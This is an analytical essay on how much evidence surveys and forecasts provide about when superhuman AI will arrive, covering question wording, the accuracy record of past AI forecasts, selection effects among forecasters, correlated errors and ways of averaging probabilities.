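The 2023 answers didn't depend entirely on wording, so they can still count as evidence about AI. Respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028, but to take 17 years to install the wiring in a new house and 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. These gaps reflect at least some difference in difficulty. The forecast date for HLMI also moved 13 years earlier while the question stayed the same, so the wording can't have caused the change.

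The survey is therefore most useful for comparing rounds. If a question's wording always adds 15 years to people's answers, it does so both before and after a breakthrough, and the change between rounds is still informative. But that change can have causes other than a breakthrough. For the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and for 11 of them it moved later. Distant dates naturally move more than close ones, but some of the 13-year change may reflect excitement about ChatGPT more than anything specific researchers had learned.

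Noise weakens evidence in a way that we can calculate. Suppose researchers' answers form a bell curve, centred on an earlier date if superhuman AI is near and on a later date if it isn't. Then the likelihood ratio for an answer is

likelihood ratio = exp(d × m / s²)

where d is the distance between the two centres, m is how far the answer falls on the early side of the midpoint between them, and s is the scatter of the answers. Doubling the scatter divides the exponent by four, so a ratio of 16 becomes a ratio of 2. A listener who began at 10% would have gone to 64% on hearing the clear answer, but goes only to 18% on hearing the noisy one. Unlimited noise would bring the ratio down to 1.

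If each person's errors are independent, asking more people makes up for the weakness of each answer. Four independent answers, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 16. Grace and colleagues point out that in other fields, the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate.

But wording pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so surveying more people makes the average more precise while leaving it too early or too late. The 17-year and 34-year forecasts for HLMI came from large random samples of the same population, so a bigger survey would probably have found the same gap. Lindley and colleagues' listener could correct a meteorologist who said "two-thirds" too often because she knew how often it had rained. Nobody knows which wording to correct here, or by how much. It therefore makes sense to treat the survey as one imprecise observation rather than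 2,778 separate ones.

We can't tell from these surveys whether superhuman AI is 10 or 20 years away, because changing the question format moves the answer by more than 10 years. The surveys are better for ruling out broad claims, such as that hardly any AI researchers take advanced AI this century seriously, or that most expected it within a few years.

The central dates are weak evidence against superhuman AI by the end of 2031, because researchers would have been somewhat more likely to give earlier dates if it were that close. The sudden shift toward earlier dates in 2023 is weak evidence for it. Anyone reading the surveys in December 2026 also knows about two years of AI progress that the 2024 respondents had not seen, and should ask what they would say now, as Elga's cloud-seeder does. The LEAP forecasts are about seven months old, so they need less adjustment. However, *Recent AI progress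 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) found that experts' recent forecasts underestimated AI progress, and if they still do, the LEAP dates may also be too late.

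## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far?

Forecasts of smaller advances in AI have been reaching their target dates for years, and researchers have scored many of them for accuracy. Most groups expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, and in mathematics they were wrong by decades. But the changes forecast in several famous predictions didn't happen on time.

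### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction forecasts described earlier, put 172 questions to 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the organisers published accuracy results in September 2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

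| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but this may be because they were optimistic about their own field and it advanced quickly, not because they understood it better. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured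 0.01 million tonnes that year, when experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

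### Two surveys of researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022. Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with actual events in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), and the 2016 respondents looked impressive. They were too early on six milestones, such as folding laundry, and too late on six others, so they showed no bias in either direction. They also expected AI to write a decent high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

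The 2022 respondents' forecasts were very inaccurate. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of this happening so early. They expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but a program had reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and respondents had put those between four and ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

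Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for a task of medium difficulty, and would have chosen the same number in any year. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have moved if respondents had given the same number of years both times. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because AI happened to reach the medium-difficulty tasks about when they had guessed.

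Metaculus users have forecast AI better than a simple rule would, but by a smaller margin than on other subjects. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by an average of 1.25 points across all the questions and 0.88 points on the AI ones. The margin may be smaller on AI because those questions were harder.

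### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Some people forecast 2025 well. The website AI Digest asked its followers where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
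| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for models helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats, but a model could also be rated high if it gave useful help to people with basic training, which they hadn't expected.

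These forecasters were unusual because half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and they followed AI closely enough to receive a newsletter about it. The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, were more cautious and less accurate. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026. The next table combines his figures with the panel's published results.

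| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
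| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level experts had expected at the end of 2030. A reader's comment below it points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in 20. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would mean eight correct answers out of 15, far too many to attribute to luck.

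Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His ranking doesn't hold for every question. When the panel forecast the year AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were already statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The question remains open because the models have yet to pull ahead, but the superforecasters' date looks the most accurate of the three.

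Todd identifies two errors in his own forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast a pace about halfway between the old one and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also misread low scores. If a model's scores on a hard test are doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% will be followed by 8% and then 16%, not the 6% that a straight-line projection would give. He says that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

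### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. The 2022 respondents moved the Putnam date 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the theorem date 29 years earlier, to 2037. These were the two largest moves towards an earlier date for any task in the survey.

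AI Impacts' 2024 survey asked about a harder task, solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. The median date was about 2054, according to Todd, who dates the survey to December 2024. Metaculus forecasters were more optimistic, and in November 2024 they expected an AI working independently to solve one by October 2039. They also gave a 40% chance that the next one solved would be solved by AI. In a later version of Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the date had moved to December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds some delay.

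In August and September 2025, just after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. This was an easier question because substantial help was enough. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of experts gave it 81% and another quarter only 30%. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% and the most sceptical quarter 10% or less, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He found few people who had predicted what followed. One was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

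In January 2026, systems from OpenAI and the start-up Harmonic together solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some mathematicians said the solution resembled earlier human work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in geometry. By July, AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

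OpenAI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations for flowing fluids always behave well, or whether some tiny part of the fluid can start to move infinitely fast. OpenAI's system found a case in which the speed becomes infinite. The system used as many as 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that they had solved several closely related problems with the help of AI. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

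One early solution alone wouldn't show that 2054 was a foolish forecast. If the chance of success were the same every year, someone who gave 50% by 2054 would be giving about 4% by September 2026, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The optimistic quarter of LEAP experts would look only moderately better, because on the same assumption a forecast of 50% by 2030 implies about 12% in the first year, compared with 2% for the sceptics. The hundreds of other solutions are stronger evidence that the late dates were a mistake, because they show that AI had become good at research mathematics and didn't just get lucky with one problem.

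Todd says he missed this because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems that already have answers and having new ideas. People who expect superhuman AI to take a long time often assume a similar gap between doing well on tests and doing original work. The gap was small in mathematics, which is good evidence against a general rule that AI can't get past known answers. But computers can often check proofs, so the mathematics results are weaker evidence about fields where nobody can quickly tell whether a new idea is right.

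### Predictions that came too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This is one of four misses in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions. The others are:

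- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Only one of the five settled predictions came true. It was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on it.

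The AI Forecast Ledger's hit rate of one in five can be reconciled with Todd's much milder verdict that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions and scores a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true, while Todd looked at the length of the delay. He found that a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. That is a small error for a product launch, but if the same proportions held for superhuman AI, "two years away" would mean two to six years, and the later end of that range falls outside the near-term window.

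Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists and that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, but the headcount tests only the second claim. Hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read scans better, because demand for scans may grow or because radiologists also do other work. His error about jobs is therefore clear evidence against forecasting jobs directly from what software can do, but weaker evidence that he misjudged the software.

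Musk's prediction is the closest of these to a forecast of superhuman AI, and it was wrong. But because superhuman AI hasn't arrived, every forecast of its arrival has either failed already or has a date that hasn't passed yet. The failures show that some people predicted it too early, but we would see the same failures whether it was three years away or 50.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though by much less. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development predicted for two years after publication would take between 27 and 34 months. They were assessing their own work, but Todd also considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. He points out that it described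 the course of events its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later than the scenario's. The scenario also greatly underestimated revenue, predicting that the biggest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### Abilities and economic effects

The AI Digest respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, which doesn't fit a pattern of forecasters underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating its effect on the economy. They probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Many had assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

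Forecasts of AI's broader economic effects have mostly been right, because they were modest. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI sales can still be enormous, since revenue of $100 billion a year is about a third of one per cent of the American economy and could double again without changing national output much.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes him and considers the survey results largely consistent with this view, except possibly for revenue. The respondents may also have done worse at forecasting real-world effects because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

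Superhuman AI is defined by what it can do, so forecasts of AI's abilities are more relevant here than forecasts of its economic effects, and they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The economic record still matters because paid work tests ability on tasks that no benchmark designer has simplified. If models score very well on benchmarks but employers still can't give them whole jobs, the reason may be slow adoption, or the models may lack something the benchmarks don't measure.

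### How many separate tests are there?

Counting each missed forecast as separate evidence exaggerates how much we have learned. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in its table tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If faster progress since 2024 drove most of the results, a forecaster who predicted slower progress would get almost every question wrong because of that one mistake.

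If we treat the 2022 tournament's four AI results as independent yes-or-no events and multiply each group's probabilities, the results are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But if a single cause produced all four results, they amount to one test, and the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

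A standard formula covers the cases in between. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then for estimating the average error n questions are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7. Nobody has measured the right correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high for benchmarks in coding and mathematics. A question about robots or about the quality of AI's scientific judgement would add more information than another ten coding tests.

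### Do good short-range scores carry over?

So far, we can tell very little from forecasters' short-range accuracy about whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. Among the AI Digest respondents, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored only slightly better than those who expected it by then, and the difference could easily be chance.

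This makes sense if people disagree mainly about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer measure of progress towards HLMI than Lifland does. Two such people could forecast every score correctly for years and still disagree by decades about when superhuman AI will arrive.

Superforecasters' general record may not carry over to AI. Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects, long ranges or events unlike those they have practised on. Their answers in the 2022 tournament also depended on how advanced AI was defined. They expected "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance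 that AI would be able to cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a comparable degree by 2070.

### Should past underestimates move the dates earlier?

Even if AI forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late, it is hard to find the right correction to apply to all their forecasts.

The LEAP panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050, about 24 years after the spring 2026 survey. On FrontierMath, models got close to the score Todd had forecast for 2030 in a fifth to a quarter of the time he had allowed, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Shortening the 24 years to the same fraction gives 2031 or 2032. But this assumes forecasters misjudge the whole distance to AGI as badly as they misjudged one mathematics test, which is a lot to infer from their fastest-moving question. Cutting the wait by only a third gives 2042.

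The size of the bias also changes over time. A reader in 2022 who had studied the 2016 survey would have found no bias and made no correction, even though researchers were about to be badly wrong. The correction also depends on the forecaster: adjusting each forecast for the forecaster's record would move the panel's dates earlier and those in *AI 2027* later.

Whether to adjust a forecast for past errors depends on whether the forecaster has already done so. If Todd has corrected his errors, as he says, moving his dates earlier because of them corrects for them twice. Dates from the 2024 survey are better candidates for adjustment, since its respondents didn't know about the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. A researcher who gave 2054 for that kind of problem and still gives the same date for AGI should be able to explain why the surprise didn't affect it.

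The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when the near-term window will have about a year left. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

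## Does it matter who is asked, and how many of them agree?

People who expect superhuman AI soon have more reason than others to join an AI company, work on AI safety or enter a forecasting tournament about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risks from AI, and a student who shares their doubts will probably choose another subject. Most of the groups whose forecasts get quoted therefore contain unusually many people who expect AI to advance quickly, and this would be true whether or not those people were right.

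A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people with suitable training expect superhuman AI by the end of 2031. If 30% of those 200 go into AI safety, compared with 3% of the other 800, the field has 84 people. Of those 84, 60 (71%) expect superhuman AI by the end of 2031, compared with 20% of everyone with suitable training.

Selection also changes how much one person's opinion should move a listener. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 would say "soon" if superhuman AI were near, and 200 would if it weren't. Hearing "soon" from a random one of the 1,000 then multiplies the odds that it is near by 1.5. Among those who went into AI safety, the shares who would say "soon" are 81% and 71%, so hearing it from one of them multiplies the odds by only 1.14. "Not soon" is stronger evidence when it comes from an AI safety researcher, because it divides the odds by about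 1.5, compared with 1.14 when it comes from a random one of the 1,000.

Surveys can also miss sceptics who refuse to answer. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, replied that he wouldn't think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". Other sceptics are never asked. People who worry about the harm AI does today but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on human extinction, so a survey conducted there would miss most of them.

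### Five groups and their dates

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety answered a survey before such a summit. Each gave the year by which they thought AI was 50% likely to be able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The table compares their median answer with those of four other groups. Conference authors forecast HLMI, and the other three groups forecast AGI, using Metaculus's four-part definition or a very similar one. Most of the four groups' dates come from 80,000 Hours, but the 50% date for Samotsvety, the team of successful forecasters, comes from Grace and colleagues.

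| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | about 2048 | 2060 |
| Conference authors | 2023 | early 2030s | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | 2043 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2030 | 2033 |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety both had excellent records on world events, yet they put a 25% chance on advanced AI arriving by dates about 19 years apart. Part of the difference is timing, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety's 2022 forecast had later dates. Samotsvety's members had also spent much more time on AI. 80,000 Hours counts this as a strength because they knew more about AI, and as a weakness because they were more likely to have thought it important from the start. It suspects that Metaculus users, too, are unusually interested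 in AI.

Timing can't explain the differences among the 2026 forecasts. The LEAP panel answered about two months after the AI safety leaders and didn't have to consider physical work, yet its median expert's overall chance of AGI didn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The AI safety leaders also agreed closely with each other. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and the latest answer was 2045, two years before the conference authors' combined date. Their milestone was easier than HLMI, and they had seen two more years of progress. Still, their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were a random sample of people who understand AI rather than attendees of the same summit.

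Selection doesn't fully explain the early dates that people in AI safety give. Grace and colleagues list two earlier forecasts by people who already worked on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky's median in 2021 was 2060, and Ajeya Cotra's in 2022 was 2040. They were forecasting a slightly different event, but evidently not everyone in AI safety has forecast the early 2030s from the start. The field's dates have moved earlier since then, and AI progress is the obvious candidate explanation.

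### Did the sceptics stay away?

The conference authors are the least selected of the five groups, since AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach, but 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't take part. AI Impacts argues that this is normal for such a large survey and points out that O'Donovan and colleagues got answers from only 4%. A normal response rate can still give a biased result, so AI Impacts looked for signs that people's opinions had affected whether they answered.

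Grace and colleagues found few signs of response bias in their survey. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and those people could have seen at most three pages, only the last of which mentioned extinction. Invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. They add that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have made up much of the sample.

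One bias that AI Impacts found makes the survey's dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others did.

A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. AI Impacts thinks the true figure is lower, but even 10%, which is 8.5% of everyone invited, would matter little. If all of those people would have answered "never", and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median date for everyone invited would move from the 50th percentile of the actual answers to the 55th.

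The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption about the other non-respondents. AI Impacts could look up where they had studied and whether they worked in industry, but not what they thought. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded to their own survey and pressed them by personal email to find out their views. Three replied, and all three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group. That is slightly reassuring, but three people are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and someone who replies to a second email may have little in common with Dreyfus.

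These checks make it unlikely that the 2047 date resulted from sceptics refusing to take part. But the respondents had already selected themselves years earlier by choosing careers in AI, and the checks can't correct for that.

### Do insiders know more or believe more?

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October, compared 1,334 of the company's staff with 10,980 American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

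The 39% leaves out everyone who answered "don't know". A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 12% to 21% of the adults chose this answer, depending on the question, and that the staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". Counting the undecided as people who didn't expect the discovery would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. The figure was 44% when the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, and the gap is very large whichever figure is used.

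One explanation is that the staff know more. They build and use advanced AI every day, and 59% of them say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the American adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. They conclude that the groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market. If so, outsiders should move their forecasts towards those of the staff. Experts' better record on recent AI progress also supports this explanation.

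The other explanation is that the staff were already convinced. They chose to work for a company whose head, Dario Amodei, has long predicted very powerful AI, and they hear from him often. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he leads them through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". Many employees also have a financial stake in the company's success.

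*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. This can support either explanation. If the staff's advantage were better knowledge of current models, the two groups should have disagreed about those too. But the staff may instead know more about how fast models are improving, because they have watched several generations from the inside and seen some that the public hasn't. The difference in time saved is also ambiguous, because many of the staff write software, which is among the things AI does best.

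The survey covered every department, so comparing them would help to separate the two explanations. If accountants and recruiters at Anthropic gave the same forecasts as researchers who work on unreleased models, company culture would be the more likely cause. Anthropic could also ask new recruits for forecasts before their first day and again a year later. A big change would at least show that they hadn't brought all of their views with them, although company memos could have caused it as easily as evidence.

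Until someone does this, a listener has to guess what share of the staff would have said yes even if AI were not on course for such discoveries. If she thinks 85% would have, one employee's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 91/85, or about 1.07. If she thinks 45% would have, the ratio is about 2.

### How many opinions are a hundred opinions?

Anthropic also put a shorter version of its questions on its website, and 23,075 people from 146 countries answered within 48 hours. That is more than twice the size of the American sample, but the respondents all chose to take a quiz about AI on an AI company's website. A larger sample doesn't correct an error that all its members share, whether it comes from how they were recruited or how a question was worded.

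The formula used earlier for counting independent benchmark questions also works for forecasters. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance s² (the average squared error, if errors are zero on average) and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has an error with variance

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If k forecasters were completely independent, the variance of their average would be s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

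k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred forecasters are worth about three, and another 900 add almost nothing.

Whether the hundred experts are independent greatly affects how far their agreement should move anyone. Suppose each gives an answer that would double a listener's odds if she heard it alone. If she treated the answers as independent, she would double her odds a hundred times and become practically certain. If the hundred experts are really worth only 3.3 independent ones, and their errors follow a bell curve, she should multiply her odds by about 10, which would take her from 10% to slightly above 50%.

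It doesn't take much copying to produce a correlation of 0.3. Imagine that each forecaster gives 40% of the weight to a source they all use and 60% to her own independent thinking, and that the source is as error-prone as she is. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is then

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

Most AI forecasters would probably consider themselves independent thinkers if they did 60% of the work themselves.

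AI forecasters often share sources. Many of them follow METR's time-horizon measurements, so if success on METR's tasks turns out to be a poor guide to real work, they will all be wrong in the same direction. They also read the same essays. The AI safety leaders could read one another's memos before their summit, although people disagree about how many had done so before answering the survey.

Deference can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Metaculus shows users the community's forecast, so someone who is unsure can stay close to it, and the next user will then see slightly stronger agreement. If nine people adjust their forecasts to match a tenth whom they all respect, ten people agree but only one has supplied evidence. Some AI researchers therefore think forecasters should publish what they believed before hearing from anyone else, even if deferring would make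 each forecast more accurate.

Forecasts from two groups may come partly from the same person. 80,000 Hours points out that Eli Lifland was one of the leaders of Samotsvety and is also one of the main forecasters at the AI Futures Project, so someone who cites both groups as separate support for short timelines is counting his judgment twice.

Agreement is not suspicious in itself. Astronomers all use the same equations and agree on the date of the next eclipse, and they are right. The correlation in the formula is between forecasters' errors, so it matters little when the errors are tiny. For superhuman AI, nobody knows how large the errors are or how closely they are correlated. Past forecasts of benchmark scores could give a rough idea, but people who made different mistakes in predicting scores may still share a mistake about what the scores mean.

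### When groups disagree

Disagreement between groups can reveal errors that agreement within each group hides. The AI safety leaders' central date is 2033, and the LEAP experts' is about 2057. If both groups were forecasting the same event, at least one of those dates would be off by 12 years or more. Yet the middle half of the AI safety leaders' answers covered only five years. The groups' definitions of AGI differed, which accounts for some of the gap, but the spread of opinion inside a group is a poor guide to how wrong the group could be.

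Someone who has heard from 50 people in one group should therefore look for a different group before hearing from 50 more in the same one. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the first 50 people provide as much evidence as 3.2 independent forecasters. Another 50 from the same group would raise that number to 3.3, while 50 from a group whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first group's would raise it to 4.8.

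Groups that disagree about the date can still revise their forecasts in the same direction. 80,000 Hours found that all five of the groups it reviewed had shortened their timelines in recent years. Since company leaders, academics and superforecasters came to the subject for different reasons, this is better evidence than a similar shift within one group. The five shifts aren't independent evidence, though, because all the groups saw ChatGPT. The trend also hasn't been completely steady, as Metaculus users pushed back both their 25% and 50% dates by two years over the year to February 2026.

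80,000 Hours compares the situation to boarding a plane when 30% of experts say it is going to explode. Nobody would board just because the other 70% disagreed. This is a good reason to take a minority of experts seriously, provided that they have examined the evidence themselves. If they joined the field because they already feared AI, and then heard the same argument from one another, a reader would need to assess that argument before giving weight to how many of them agree.

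### Combining the forecasts

Someone who wants a single probability has to average the forecasts somehow, and the two main methods can give quite different results. Suppose one group gives superhuman AI a 40% chance by the end of 2031 and another gives it 5%. The average of the probabilities is 22.5%. The other method is to convert each probability p into log-odds,

log(p / (1 − p))

then average those and convert the result back into a probability. This gives 16%. It is lower because 5% is a strong opinion on the log-odds scale, while 40% is close to neutral.

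Averaging probabilities makes sense when forecasters have incompatible views of the world and the listener doesn't know whose is right. If one group gives a 40% chance and another gives 5%, and she thinks they are equally likely to understand AI, she should weight them equally, which gives 22.5%. Much of the dispute over superhuman AI is like this, including the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil about whether AI can accelerate its own development.

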